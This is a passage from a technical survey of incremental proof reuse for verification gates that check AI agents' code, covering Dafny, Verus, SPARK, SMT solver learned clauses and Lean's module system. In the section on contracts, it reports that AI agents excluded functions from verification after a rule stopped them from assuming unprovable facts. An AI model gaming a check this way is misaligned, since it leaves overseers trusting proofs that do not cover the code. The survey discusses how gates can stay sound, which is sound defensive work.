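| seven independent functions, 54 lines | yes | 1,127 ms | 49 ms | 23 |
| the same seven and one that calls them all, 60 lines | yes | 1,188 ms | 221 ms | 5.4 |
| aircraft collision avoidance, 180 lines | no | 14.1 s | 11.1 s | 1.3 |
| red-black trees, 434–450 lines | no | 640–2,416 s | 90–1,612 s | 1.3–24.8 |

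The speed-ups in the table are calculated from the average times. The paper's text gives lower average speed-ups for two rows, about 15 for the seven independent functions and 4.7 for the version with a common caller.

The single-function programs gain little because almost any edit affects the whole program. Putting seven of the functions in one file raises the speed-up to 23, but this is an artificial best case, since none of them calls another. One of the seven accounts for most of the solving time. After an edit to any of the other six, checking one function at a time cuts the time from about 1,260 milliseconds to between 9 and 35. After an edit to the slow function, it cuts the time only from 320 milliseconds to 223, a factor of 1.4.

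Program size does not explain the speed-up, which is only 1.3 for the 180-line program. Without contracts, an edit near the start of an execution forces the verifier to repeat nearly everything that follows. The red-black trees, a kind of self-balancing search tree, also have no contracts, and their speed-up depends on which function changes. Replacing a loop in the function that finds the smallest element affected little else, so re-verification took 90 seconds instead of 2,249. The algorithm constantly calls the two functions that rotate the tree, and after they were merged, re-verification took 1,612 seconds instead of 2,416.

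### What Dafny, Verus and SPARK reuse today

**Dafny.** The manual for Dafny's older editor server describes a cache that starts empty whenever the user opens a file. A gate that launched a new server for every submission would therefore not benefit from it. Authors can also manually limit what a run verifies. According to Dafny's *Releases* page, `--filter-symbol` restricts verification to definitions whose names contain a given text, and `--filter-position` can select a single assertion by its line. An agent can use these options to test a repair quickly, but the gate must still verify everything else.

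Some systems that use Dafny cache results only for whole programs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reuses a cached verdict when an identical program has already been checked in the same training step. This saves time when a model resubmits its work unchanged, but adding a line anywhere in the file means a full check.

Verus automatically reuses verification results at the level of the crate, a Rust library or executable that the compiler builds as one piece. According to the Verus guide, `cargo verus verify` rechecks only changed crates and the crates that depend on them. To do this, it stores a file of verification data next to each compiled library, and Rust's build tool detects when that file changes. A one-line edit in a large crate can therefore trigger many more proofs than it would under Boogie's per-function cache.

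A second command, `cargo verus focus`, skips the proofs of dependencies. Verus keeps the results in a separate directory so that a later full run does not reuse them as complete results, and the guide recommends a full run before committing code. COCONUT-SVSM, a security component for confidential virtual machines, makes `focus` the default for its developers, who can also restrict a run to one module or function.

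A failed proof can take longer than a successful one, because the solver stops as soon as it finds a proof but may keep searching when there isn't one. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) tested this by removing randomly chosen assertions from verified Verus functions so that verification would almost certainly fail. In 78% of cases, Verus reported the failure within twice the time the original proof took. For an agent whose early attempts mostly fail, this figure is more relevant than the time a successful proof takes.

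GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK, reuses results at several levels. Moy explains in an older post, *GNATprove Tips and Tricks*, that it skips a source file if neither the file nor anything it depends on has changed. Otherwise, it generates the proof obligations again, hashes each one and calls a solver only for those it has not already proved. Each obligation depends only on the definitions it refers to, so most keep their hashes after a local edit. GNATprove saves its results in session files, which survive a restart. Teams often update these files in a nightly run and share them through version control.

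*Hash it and Cache it* (Kanig, 2017) describes a shared cache for GNATprove, which at the time could not reuse a proof missing from the current session, such as one a colleague had just done on another machine. GNATprove hashes the whole intermediate file that it would send to its proof stage, together with the relevant settings, and checks a server on the network to see whether the same file has been processed before. If so, it skips the proof stage, where it usually spends most of its time. The cache can now also be an ordinary directory. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* says to expect significant speed-ups once the cache is full, but gives no figures.

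Session files also allow a *replay*, which runs the stored proofs again to confirm them. AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* explains that a replay uses the solver that succeeded last time, with slightly higher limits, so it spends no time on solvers that failed. If that solver is not installed, GNATprove prints a warning but still marks the check as proved. A gate that relies on replay should treat the warning as a rejection.

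Unproved obligations can still take a long time, since GNATprove retries them whenever an edit makes it analyse their file again. It allows each of three solvers 5 seconds per attempt at proof level 2 and 60 seconds at level 4. If the solvers run one after another, an obligation that none of them can prove could take three minutes at level 4.

A project's own tooling can reuse proof results in larger units than the verifier does. adacovex's *Proving and writing SPARK proofs* describes a small project that stores the result of an entire proof run under one key. Any edit to the source changes the key, and so does an edit to the manual if the program includes a copy of it.

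*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the largest recent SPARK example, a collection of security software that includes encryption routines and network protocols. AI agents wrote most of the collection's 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. A full run takes hours, so an agent that waited for one after each revision could make only a few revisions a day.

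Philipp gives no times for individual modules, but the saving from a partial run can be estimated from the number of obligations. The SSH module, which handles encrypted remote connections, has 1,190 obligations, or 2.4% of the total. If all obligations took equally long, checking that module alone would reduce a four-hour run to about six minutes. They certainly don't, so this estimate is rough. Line counts would be a worse guide because the number of obligations per line varies widely. A hash map with a full functional specification has about 2,800 obligations per thousand lines, while the SSH module, for which GNATprove proved only the absence of run-time errors, has about 310.

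### Who writes the contracts?

Modular verification requires someone to write the contracts and loop invariants. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) measured similar effort for proofs of memory safety in individual functions. These proofs used bounded model checking, which explores a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of loop passes. For each function, the person writing the proof had to describe the surrounding code, which is much of what a contract does. The median proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run. Running time depended strongly on the size of the logical formula and hardly at all on the size of the program.

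Contracts can also cause a verifier to reject correct code. If the contract of `reverse` did not specify the result, the verifier could not prove that `main` receives a reversed array, even though the program works. The author would have to strengthen the contract and prove `reverse` again.

Language models can now do much of this work. In Lin and colleagues' system, each function has its own AI agent, which drafts the function's contract and invariants and checks them with Frama-C, a verifier for C. The agent guesses the contracts of the functions that its own function calls from their code, so it can start before those functions are finished, and it corrects its work later if the guesses were wrong. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system took an average of 339 minutes to annotate a security-certificate parser with 210 functions and 20,423 lines, a job that had previously taken experts months.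 Frama-C then proved every check for run-time errors, such as invalid memory accesses. But about 9% of the obligations from the drafted annotations remained unproved, so a gate that required all of them would still have rejected the parser.

Per-function caching saves least on edits to contracts, which are frequent while the contracts are still drafts. Suppose the first draft of `reverse` requires a non-negative length but forgets to require valid memory. The call to `swap` then fails verification, so `reverse` needs a stronger precondition. Each caller of `reverse` must be rechecked, and if a caller's own precondition is too weak, it must be strengthened too and that function's callers rechecked. In the certificate parser, such a chain can be 16 calls long. Lin and colleagues limit the rechecking by stopping the chain at any function whose checks still succeed under the new contract. Even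 so, modular checking should help an agent much more once it has settled the contracts and is changing only function bodies.

An agent can't get a false result accepted just by writing a bad contract for an internal function. If the contract guarantees more than the function does, the function's own proof fails, and if it guarantees too little, a caller's proof fails. This protection is lost if the agent can exclude the function from verification. Philipp found that agents did this in many places after a rule stopped them from assuming facts they could not prove.

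The protection also does not extend to the outermost contracts, which no caller tests. In Philipp's SSH module, the agent swapped two inputs in the calculation of the encryption keys. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because no contract specified how the keys should be calculated. The mistake became apparent only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first packet failed.

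## What can an SMT solver carry over from one query to the next?

After an edit to one function, a modular verifier still has to send that function's obligations to the solver. Many of them share most of their content with queries the solver has just answered, and a solver that starts every search from scratch repeats the shared reasoning. A solver can keep some of that reasoning between queries, but keeping too much would make it give wrong answers.

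### How a solver learns

An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with separate modules for arithmetic, arrays and so on. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, illustrate the search with this formula:

*(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0*

Suppose the solver tries setting both `x > 0` and `y > 0` to true. The arithmetic module finds that this contradicts `x + y < 0`, so the solver adds the *clause* *not (x > 0) or not (y > 0)*. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The solver then undoes its last choice and continues. From then on, choosing `x > 0` immediately rules out `y > 0`, so the solver does not try the same combination again.

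A learned clause follows from the formula, so every solution of the formula also satisfies the clause. Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so the clause stays valid. But removing a constraint can let in new solutions that violate the clause. If we drop `x + y < 0` from the example, `x = 1, y = 1` becomes a solution, and the learned clause wrongly excludes it. *Tarmo* (2009), a framework for running such checks in parallel, avoids the problem by never actually removing a clause.

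### Two ways to take a constraint back

A verifier often needs to replace a constraint. The two queries below differ only in their third part. They are an example from *Making Incremental SMT Solving Work for Logic Programming Systems*, by Bembenek, Ballantyne and colleagues, in reverse order. Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

```
Query 1:  (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z) ∧ ¬y ∧ z     no solution
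Query 2:  (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z) ∧  y ∧ z     solution: x false, y and z true
```

A verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, so "no solution" means the obligation holds. The change from query 1 to query 2 is therefore like an edit that introduces a bug.

In query 1, the solver can derive `y ∨ ¬z` from the first two constraints. If `x` is true, the second constraint makes `z` false, and if `x` is false, the first makes `y` true. The solver can also derive `¬x` from the second constraint and `z`, and `x` from the first constraint and `¬y`. These two facts contradict each other, so query 1 has no solution. But `x` depended on `¬y`, which query 2 does not contain. A solver that kept `x` would wrongly conclude that query 2 has no solution either, and the gate would accept the bug.

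**Push and pop** arrange the constraints in a stack. A push opens a new level, and a pop discards the top level and everything the solver derived from it. If each constraint has its own level, in the order shown, the solver has to pop `z` before it can remove `¬y`. This also discards `¬x`, although `¬x` is still valid in query 2. If the client had put `z` below `¬y`, the solver could have kept both `z` and `¬x`.

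**Solving under assumptions** gives each constraint a switch, a new true-or-false variable that implies the constraint. The client lists the switches that should be on for each query:

```
s1 → (x ∨ y)
s2 → (¬x ∨ ¬z)
s3 → ¬y
s4 → z
check with s1, s2, s3, s4 on      // query 1: no solution
s5 → y
check with s1, s2, s4, s5 on      // query 2: solution found
```

The client never deletes anything. When the solver learns a clause from a switched constraint, the switch ends up in the clause:

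| Fact | Clause the solver stores | For query 2 with push/pop | For query 2 with switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y ∨ ¬z` | `¬s1 ∨ ¬s2 ∨ y ∨ ¬z` | kept | kept |
| `¬x` | `¬s2 ∨ ¬s4 ∨ ¬x` | lost | kept |
| `x` | `¬s1 ∨ ¬s3 ∨ x` | lost | kept, but without effect |

In the last row, `s3` is off, so the solver can make it false, which is enough to satisfy the clause. If a later revision brings `¬y` back, the client can turn `s3` on again and the old clause takes effect immediately.

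Some solvers use switches internally to implement push and pop. *Pushing the envelope of Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear-Arithmetic Cost Functions* (2014) describes this for MathSAT5, and Bjorner describes it for Z3 in *how incremental solving works in z3*. The solver can then keep clauses that don't depend on the popped level after a pop. The main remaining difference is that a stack only lets the client remove what it added last.

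Bembenek and colleagues measured how much this matters in Formulog, a logic programming language whose runtime decides the order of the queries. Compared with clearing the solver's state after each query, switches were faster in 79 of 105 experiments, and push/pop in only 39. On the largest input to a type checker, with about 90,000 queries, switches were at least 17.8 times as fast and push/pop at least 12.0 times. The true factors are probably higher, because the version without reuse hit its one-hour limit. When they made the program explore one path at a time, so that consecutive queries shared long beginnings, push/pop was faster than switches in 54 of 84 experiments. An AI agent may revise any part of a program, which seems closer to the first set of experiments, where the runtime chose the order.

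Switches often slowed the solver down on formulas that combined arrays with integer arithmetic, and with the solver Yices some runs timed out. In the large type-checking run, Z3 returned "unknown" for 546 queries, 146 of which it could answer with push/pop. A gate has to reject on "unknown", so it would need to retry these queries, as Formulog does.

### Gains when the formula only grows

Bounded model checking, which covers only a fixed number *k* of loop passes, suits this kind of reuse particularly well. Nobody knows in advance how many passes will expose a bug, so the checker tries *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each formula contains nearly all of the previous one.

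Schrammel, Kroening and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software (extended version)*, added incremental solving to CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Each further loop pass only adds constraints, but the question changes from whether there is an error in the first *k* passes to whether there is one in the first *k* + 1, so they gave each version of the question its own switch and turned the old one off. On 60 industrial programs, mostly from cars, the incremental version was on average over 5 times as fast as the best version without reuse, and about 10 times as fast on the harder programs with bugs.

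The speedup from incremental solving grew with the number of passes through the main loop. In one experiment, a tool used CBMC to generate tests for an engine's fuel controller. Incremental solving cut the total time from 152 minutes to 70 with 10 passes, and from 377 minutes to 109 with 50.

Learned clauses account for only part of this saving. Reuse cut the total time for the 60 programs from 11,811 seconds to 2,151, and the part spent in the solver's search from 3,317 seconds to 582. The search therefore accounted for about 28% of the time saved. The rest was saved outside the search, in steps such as parsing the program, unrolling its loops and building the formula. A verifier that kept its solver running but rebuilt every formula from scratch would miss much of the benefit.

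Reuse still made the search much faster. Without it, the solver spent 784 seconds on the deepest formulas alone, more than the incremental version spent searching at all depths combined. Guessing the right depth at the first attempt would therefore have saved less search time than reuse did.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, report that ESBMC, a bounded model checker that can use several SMT solvers, ran more than 3 times faster on programs that need deep unrolling. Programs dominated by loops gained most. The tests used ESBMC 5.0 and were published in 2018, and Cordeiro leads the tool's development. Counting loop passes suggests a much larger gain, but the count measures the size of the formulas, not how hard they are to solve. To reach depth *n*, a checker without reuse processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 passes, while a checker that adds one pass at a time processes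 *n*. For *n* = 50, that is 1,275 passes against 50.

Dantas and colleagues also describe when reuse stops paying off:

- If a change does more than add constraints, some learned clauses may become invalid. ESBMC then has to pop the whole stack and loses the benefit.
- Memory use grows with depth and can become prohibitive beyond about 500 passes.
- The solver Boolector clears all learned clauses at every push, so it gains nothing from reuse on deep unrollings. Z3, cvc5, Bitwuzla, MathSAT and Yices 2 support push and pop fully.

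ESBMC sometimes uses *k-induction* to prove a property for any number of loop passes. It assumes that the property has held for *k* steps and tries to prove it for the next. If the proof fails, ESBMC may add a further assumption, which invalidates part of what the solver has already derived. ESBMC keeps the two halves of the proof on separate stacks so that it redoes only one of them.

### When reuse makes the solver slower

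Solvers normally simplify the formula before and during the search. Suppose `x` appears only in the constraint `x = y + 1`. Whatever `y` is, some value of `x` satisfies the constraint, so a solver can drop it. But if the next query adds `x > 100`, the constraint matters again. An incremental solver must be able to undo such a simplification or do without it.

*Backtrackable Inprocessing* (2026) explains that simplification during the search originally worked only for single queries in SAT solvers, which handle only true-or-false variables. The widely used SAT solver CaDiCaL now supports it in incremental mode, with some limitations. Z3 is less far along. In October 2025, its *RELEASE NOTES* still listed global incremental preprocessing for its older core as a planned feature. A Z3 change titled *Fix soundness bug in sat.smt incremental mode* switched off one simplification in a newer core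 because it had caused Z3 to report a solution that did not exist during an incremental session. At a gate, that error would reject a correct program, which is bad but safer than accepting an incorrect one.

Users have found incremental mode both faster and slower. Liu, in *what are the benefits of incremental solving*, ran 500 queries in 0.01 seconds with push/pop and 16 seconds without. A reply on the same page explains that Z3 switches to a different solver when push/pop is used, and that this solver is usually slower on single queries. Braione, in *z3 smt when should i prefer push pop to reset*, generally got the best results with push/pop but found a few cases where resetting Z3 after every query was over ten times faster. These are individual reports about older versions of Z3, so I'd take them as evidence that the effect exists, but not of how large it is today.

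Schrammel and colleagues measured the trade-off more systematically. With simplification and a step that removes irrelevant parts of the formula, incremental solving was over 5 times as fast as the best version without reuse. Without those steps, it was still about 3.5 times as fast.

A gate with spare processors can send the same obligation to both an incremental solver and a fresh one, and accept whichever proof arrives first.

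### From one revision to the next

All the reuse described so far happens within one running solver process. Learned clauses are held in that process's memory, so a gate that starts a new verifier for every submission loses them. Keeping the process running has limited benefit, because a revision usually removes constraints as well as adding them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses learned clauses when the neural network stays fixed and the property or input range changes, whereas a gate on an AI agent's code typically checks a changing program against a fixed specification.

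Keeping solver state between queries can also make verdicts harder to reproduce, because an answer may depend on what the solver did before. F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, normally sends all its queries to one Z3 process. According to F*'s *Profiling Z3 queries*, an option starts a fresh process for each query, which is a bit slower but more robust.

A record of which facts each proof needed can still be useful after a revision. When a solver proves that a set of constraints has no solution, it can report an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset that has no solution by itself. Switches make this easy, and lecture slides from the University of Waterloo show how Z3 returns the switches whose constraints it used. If query 1 above also contained a hundred constraints about other variables, the core could still be just the four shown.

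F* stores cores in this way. One option records a *hint* for each query, and another applies the hints on the next run to leave out facts that the earlier proof did not use. The solver still has to find a proof, but it searches among far fewer facts.

A wrong hint cannot make the gate accept a false result, because if some of the constraints have no solution, adding the rest cannot create one. A hint that leaves out too many constraints can only make the proof fail, and the verifier can then try the full query. This is an advantage over a stored verdict, which the gate accepts without a new proof. The hint can also be useful after the formula has changed, unlike the stored query results in Ding and Shang's checker.

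Hints can also carry a result from one kind of checker to another. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) modifies cvc5 to record facts it derives during a proof, and turns them into a Lean proof script that the user can read and edit. Lean then checks the script on later runs without calling cvc5. The conversion sometimes fails, but the hints make Lean's own automation considerably more likely to find the proof.

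### Writing the hints into the program

*Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization* (Gopinathan, Spiliopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents Axolocl, a tool that rewrites a verified Boogie program so that each check includes only the background facts it needs.

These background facts, or axioms, often apply to all values of some type. Here are two about lists:

```
A1:  for all l, r:   NonEmpty(Append(l, r)) = (NonEmpty(l) or NonEmpty(r))
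A2:  for all s:      NonEmpty(s) = (1 <= Length(s))
```

The solver can't try every list, so each axiom has a *trigger*, a pattern that determines when the solver applies it. Suppose the trigger of A1 is `NonEmpty(Append(l, r))` and that of A2 is `NonEmpty(s)`. To prove that appending two non-empty lists `x` and `y` gives a non-empty list, the solver needs only A1. But `x`, `y` and the combined list also match the trigger of A2, so the solver applies A2 three times unnecessarily. Each application can introduce new expressions that match further triggers. A large query contains thousands of such axioms, and the solver can spend most of its search applying irrelevant ones.

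Axolocl starts from a successful verification and gets the unsatisfiable core of each assertion from Z3. The core is sometimes too small to repeat the proof. Suppose the trigger of A1 were instead the pair `Length(l)`, `Length(r)`. A1 would still be enough to prove the result, but the query contains no `Length` expression until the solver applies A2. With only the core, the solver would never use A1, and the proof would fail. Gopinathan and colleagues call an axiom like A2 a *lurking axiom*. F*'s wiki describes the same problem with F*'s hints. Axolocl finds lurking axioms in Z3's log, which records how applying one axiom made it possible to apply another. It works backwards from each axiom in the core and adds every axiom it finds.

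It then puts each axiom behind a guard and rewrites each assertion `P` like this:

```
if (*) {                // the verifier must consider both branches
  assume use_A1(true);  // make A1 available here
  assert P;             // prove P
  assume false;         // end this branch
}
assume P;               // the other branch continues with P as a known fact
```

The expression `use_A1(true)` is an extra trigger, without which the solver can't apply A1. The first branch proves `P`, which justifies assuming it in the second. The rewritten program means the same as the original, so an unmodified verifier can check it.

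Gopinathan and colleagues tested this on 365 Boogie files that took more than two seconds to verify. They came from seven Dafny projects and the test suite of Viper, another verification system. The table gives the total solver time for each source:

| Source | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viper test suite | 3,070 s | 711 s | 4.3 |
| Komodo, isolated execution environments | 45 s | 15 s | 3.0 |
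| Cedar, access control | 967 s | 349 s | 2.8 |
| Daisy-NFSD, file system | 69 s | 50 s | 1.4 |
| VeriBetrKV, key-value store | 6,569 s | 5,757 s | 1.1 |
| EVM disassembler | 141 s | 131 s | 1.1 |
| Dafny-VMC, random sampling | 2 s | 2 s | 1.0 |
| AWS cryptographic library | 370 s | 380 s | 1.0 |

Files that originally took over a minute became up to 1,000 times faster, and none of them became slower. One file that took about 35 seconds became four times slower. The total time across all eight sources fell from 11,233 to 7,395 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The large speed-ups were therefore limited to a few slow files, but such files often determine how long a gate takes.

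Verification of the AWS library got no faster, even though Axolocl cut its axiom applications by a factor of 3.2. The library was the only actively maintained project that ran verification on every change, and Gopinathan and colleagues suspect that its developers had already tuned it by hand. A project whose gate has been slow for years may have less to gain than a new one written by an AI agent.

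On the Viper files, choosing axioms separately for each assertion made verification 4.8 times faster, but making all the axioms that a procedure needed available throughout the procedure made verification slower than it was originally.

Gopinathan and colleagues did not have access to the projects' revision histories, so they could not test the hints on real revisions. Instead, they renamed symbols and reordered assertions in the solver's input, which does not change its meaning but would make a simple cache miss. The speed-ups for the slowest files largely persisted. However, an AI agent usually changes what the code does, and its new version may need an axiom that the old proof did not use. The localized check would then fail on correct code, and the gate would have to repeat it with all axioms available.

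Localization also needs a successful proof to start from. It can speed up assertions that an agent has already verified, but the assertion the agent is stuck on has no core to reuse, so each attempt at it still requires a full search.

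## How does Lean avoid rebuilding everything that depends on an edited file?

A Lean project consists of files that import one another, and Mathlib has more than 9,000 of them. Before November 2025, changing the proof of a theorem in one of Mathlib's basic files forced Lean to rebuild every file that imported it, directly or indirectly. Now Lean usually rebuilds only the edited file after such a change.

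Ullrich distinguishes three levels at which Lean can reuse earlier results:

- **Files.** Lake, Lean's standard build tool, decides which files to rebuild and keeps the compiled versions of the others.
- **Declarations.** Inside an edited file, Lean can keep its results for the definitions and theorems above the edit.
- **Tactics.** Inside an edited proof, Lean can keep the steps above the edit.

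### Why a new proof used to spread

Lean saves the result of checking a file in a compiled `.olean` file, which it loads when another file imports the original. These compiled files used to hold everything in the source, including complete proof terms, so a new proof produced a different `.olean` and Lake had to treat every importing file as out of date. Early cutoff could not stop the rebuilds from spreading, because imports were transitive. If C imported B and B imported A, checking C also loaded A's `.olean`, so a change to A could affect C even if B's `.olean` stayed the same.

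Lake couldn't ignore changes to proofs, because tactics in later files could depend on them. For example, `dsimp` simplifies expressions using only equations that hold by definition, and it used to inspect a theorem's proof to check whether the theorem was one. A new proof of the same statement could therefore change what `dsimp` did in another file. According to the release notes *Lean 4.22.0 (2025-08-14)* (Lean Language Reference, 2025), Lean now marks such theorems with an explicit attribute, so it can reliably leave proofs out of the information available to other files.

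### Why the statement is enough

Leaving proofs out is sound because Lean's logic has *proof irrelevance*, which means that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. For example, each element of `Fin 10`, the type of natural numbers below 10, is a pair of a number and a proof that the number is below 10. If `p` and `q` are different proofs that 3 is below 10, then `⟨3, p⟩` and `⟨3, q⟩` are the same element, so no theorem can hold for one and fail for the other. A later file depends only on the statement having an accepted proof, much as a caller relies on a function's contract and not on its body.

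Definitions are different because Lean can hide their bodies only if other files can use theorems about them instead. Suppose one file defines `width` as 64, and another proves `width * 2 = 128` by replacing `width` with its value. If the value changes to 32, that proof fails.

### What one file can see of another

The module system lets authors draw this line themselves:

```
module

def step : Nat := 8                       -- wholly private

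public def width : Nat := 64              -- name and type public, body private

@[expose] public def height : Nat := 32   -- body public as well

public theorem width_pos : 0 < width := by
  simp [width]                            -- statement public, proof private
```

The keyword `module` at the top of a file turns on Lean's module system for that file. Everything in the file is then private unless the author marks it `public`. For a definition, `public` exports the name and type, and `@[expose]` also exports the body. Proofs always stay private.

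Lean enforces the boundary between public and private data, so Lake can ignore private data when it decides what to rebuild, without relying on the author's judgement. In an example from The Lean Language Reference's *Visibility*, a public abbreviation stands for a private number. Lean rejects the abbreviation with the error "Unknown identifier", because it would make no sense in a file that has no access to the number.

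Imports are also private by default. If B imports A privately and C imports B, a change to A's public data forces a rebuild of B, but C needs rebuilding only if B's public data changes as a result. Ullrich's summary is that private changes don't spread beyond the file they are made in, while public ones spread only as far as the next import.

Mathlib's developers tested this before switching over and reported the results in a discussion titled *moving to the module system* (Morrison, 2025). In one test, they edited Mathlib's basic file on the real numbers, adding two comments and a proof step that does nothing. Lake went through 7,479 build jobs, rebuilt only that file and finished in 3.7 seconds, of which the file itself took 1.8. A full build of Mathlib takes about three and a half core-hours, which averages about 1.5 core-seconds per file. Rebuilding a typical file after an edit inside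 a proof should therefore take only seconds, though a file with one very slow proof will take much longer.

In the first version, some proof edits still triggered rebuilds downstream. When Morrison replaced a proof step with `sorry`, the rest of the library did not have to be rebuilt. But when Morrison replaced a step with a different correct one, Lean rebuilt everything downstream. Some tactics create private helper declarations while they run, and a compatibility option was exporting them. The developers fixed this the same evening. The problem wasted time on extra checks but was otherwise harmless. Lean 4.33 later fixed a separate soundness bug in the module system.

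A file that contains `sorry` still compiles, so the gate's axiom check has to follow the private proofs as well as the public statements.

Mathlib's switch to the module system made little difference to a full build, which took 2% more processor instructions and 0.5% less time in the developers' benchmark. But peak memory for building or importing Mathlib fell by 2.8 GB, or 48%, because about 64% of its compiled data is private and most files no longer need to load that part of their imports. A gate whose memory limits the number of Lean processes could run nearly twice as many. Projects that import Mathlib get none of this saving unless they have also adopted the module system.

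### Which edits still spread

The table assumes that files import one another publicly, as most of Mathlib's did after the switch.

| Edit to a file | What Lake rebuilds |
|---|---|
| new proof of an existing theorem | that file |
| new body for a definition that is not exposed | that file |
| new private lemma | that file |
| new public theorem | that file and everything downstream |
| new statement for a public theorem | that file and everything downstream |
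| new body for an exposed definition | that file and everything downstream |

A file can ask for another file's private data with `import all`, in which case the first three edits affect it too.

A new public theorem forces many rebuilds even when no other file uses it yet. A participant in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system* (Morrison, 2025) explained that a later file may contain `try exact my_theorem`, which uses a theorem of that name if there is one and otherwise does nothing, so adding the theorem changes what the line does. A new theorem can also change the results of tactics that search the library for useful lemmas.

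An AI agent working inside a large library can avoid many of these rebuilds by keeping its helper lemmas private. Most Mathlib files begin with a line that makes everything below it public, so the agent has to write `private` in front of each helper. Without it, adding a three-line lemma to a basic file can trigger thousands of rebuilds.

Mathlib's definitions have gained much less than its proofs. When its developers moved the library to the module system, they exposed nearly all definitions to avoid breaking anything, and The Lean Language Reference recommends the same first step to others. Sullivan (2026), in *Lean 4.27 Module System*, followed this pattern in two other codebases totalling about 1,500 modules and called the experience "rather painful". Developers can hide definitions afterwards, but they have to do it piece by piece and supply theorems for the facts other files still rely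 on.

Morrison gives the example of the real numbers, which Mathlib constructs from Cauchy sequences (sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close together). Hardly anyone who uses the real numbers needs to know that. If Mathlib hid the construction, changing a definition about Cauchy sequences would make Lean rebuild files only as far as the construction, not every file that uses the real numbers.

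More precise imports would also reduce rebuilding. Ullrich was developing a tool to suggest them. For a Mathlib file about spheres, it proposed replacing one public import with one public and four private ones. The private imports appeared to be needed only for proofs, so changes to them would no longer trigger rebuilds of other files through this one. The tool made hundreds or thousands of such suggestions, and Ullrich expected people to review them because the best imports for the build may be harder to maintain.

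Projects that have not switched to the module system have held back this kind of restructuring. Their files can see all the private data of the files they import, so they may get slower when Mathlib's developers reorganise it around the new boundaries. Ullrich (2026) announced in September that Mathlib would soon warn these projects, so that its developers could restructure more boldly. A month earlier, Lean 4.33 had added a setting that lets any library give such a warning.

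### Downloading instead of rebuilding

Most people who use Mathlib download the `.olean` files that its servers produced for the same version and never build the library themselves. The module system splits each compiled file into parts. The part that an ordinary import needs is 60% smaller than the old file, although the parts together are slightly larger than it. At the time of the switch to the module system, the download tool still fetched every part. In April 2026, Ullrich listed downloading only the necessary parts as future work.

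Downloaded files save time only if the gate fetches the right ones. In February 2026, Michael Stoll added a single space to a file that almost nothing else in Mathlib imports. *CI inefficiency?* (Stoll, 2026) describes how, within Mathlib, the automatic build rebuilt that file, the one file that imports it and the file that lists the whole library, as expected. It then also built many tests and many files in two companion collections, Archive and Counterexamples, although none of them used the new material.

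The module system was probably not the cause. Another contributor recalled that the build server downloads compiled files only for the version of Mathlib that a proposed change started from, not for earlier commits of the same proposal. If so, the server repeats some work on every commit, however small the edit. GitHub was also having problems that day, and nobody in the discussion confirmed the cause.

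The same policy would be slow for an AI agent. Suppose its first revision changes an exposed definition on which 3,000 files depend, and the next 19 revisions only adjust a proof. A gate that always starts from the original version would rebuild the 3,000 files 20 times. If the gate also kept the compiled files from the agent's previous submission, it would rebuild the 3,000 files once.

Lean 4.22 introduced Lake's own cache in August 2025 as an experimental way to share compiled files between copies of a project on one machine, and Lake can now also use a remote cache. Lake hashes a file's inputs, looks up which outputs are recorded under that hash, and then fetches each output by the hash of its content.

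Suppose again that C imports B and B imports A. In simplified form, the first pair of keys below is the recursive kind described earlier, and the second is the kind that early cutoff needs:

```
With source files as inputs:
  key(B) = hash(source of B, key(A))
  key(C) = hash(source of C, key(B))

With public outputs as inputs:
  key(B) = hash(source of B, public output of A)
  key(C) = hash(source of C, public output of B)
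```

If an agent changes a proof in A, both upper keys change, but the lower ones stay the same because A's public output is unchanged. Lake can then reuse the compiled versions of B and C even though one of their indirect inputs has changed. In April 2026, Ullrich described this as an extension in progress.

Several releases since then have improved the cache:

- **Lean 4.32 (July)** stores only one copy of identical files, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0 (2026-07-13)* (2026).
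- **Lean 4.33 (August)** packs identical outputs into identical archives, whichever machine or source version produced them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) gives the example of a comment edit in an imported file, after which Lake has no new archive data to upload.
- **Lean 4.34 (September)** can download the compiled files of one chosen package. A cache failure also no longer makes a strict build fail, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) explains.

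A cache can also fail when Lean misidentifies its own version. During the move to the module system, Ullrich's machine rebuilt all of Mathlib while Morrison's used the cache, because an environment variable on Ullrich's machine affected how Lean identified its version. Real version changes make all the old compiled files unusable, and they are frequent. The list in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* (2026) shows a new stable version about once a month, most recently 4.36.0 on 16 November 2026.

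### Reuse inside an edited file

Lake's smallest unit is the file, so an ordinary command-line build checks an edited file from the beginning. In an editor, Lean can do better. It compares the new text with the old and keeps its results for everything strictly above the first difference:

```
theorem first : ...         -- kept

theorem second : ... := by
  intro n                   -- kept
  simp                      -- edited, so Lean runs it again
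  omega                     -- runs again

theorem third : ...         -- elaborated again
```

Lean elaborates `third` again even if it is unrelated to `second`. A Lean command can change the meaning of the text below it, for example by introducing new notation or adding a lemma that `simp` uses automatically. To reuse the earlier result for `third`, Lean would have to track which of these changes `third` relied on. Ullrich describes the current method as purely syntactic "for now".

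The saving therefore depends on where the edit is. If declaration *i* takes time *tᵢ* to elaborate and the edit is at its start, then

*speed-up = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁ + … + tₙ)*

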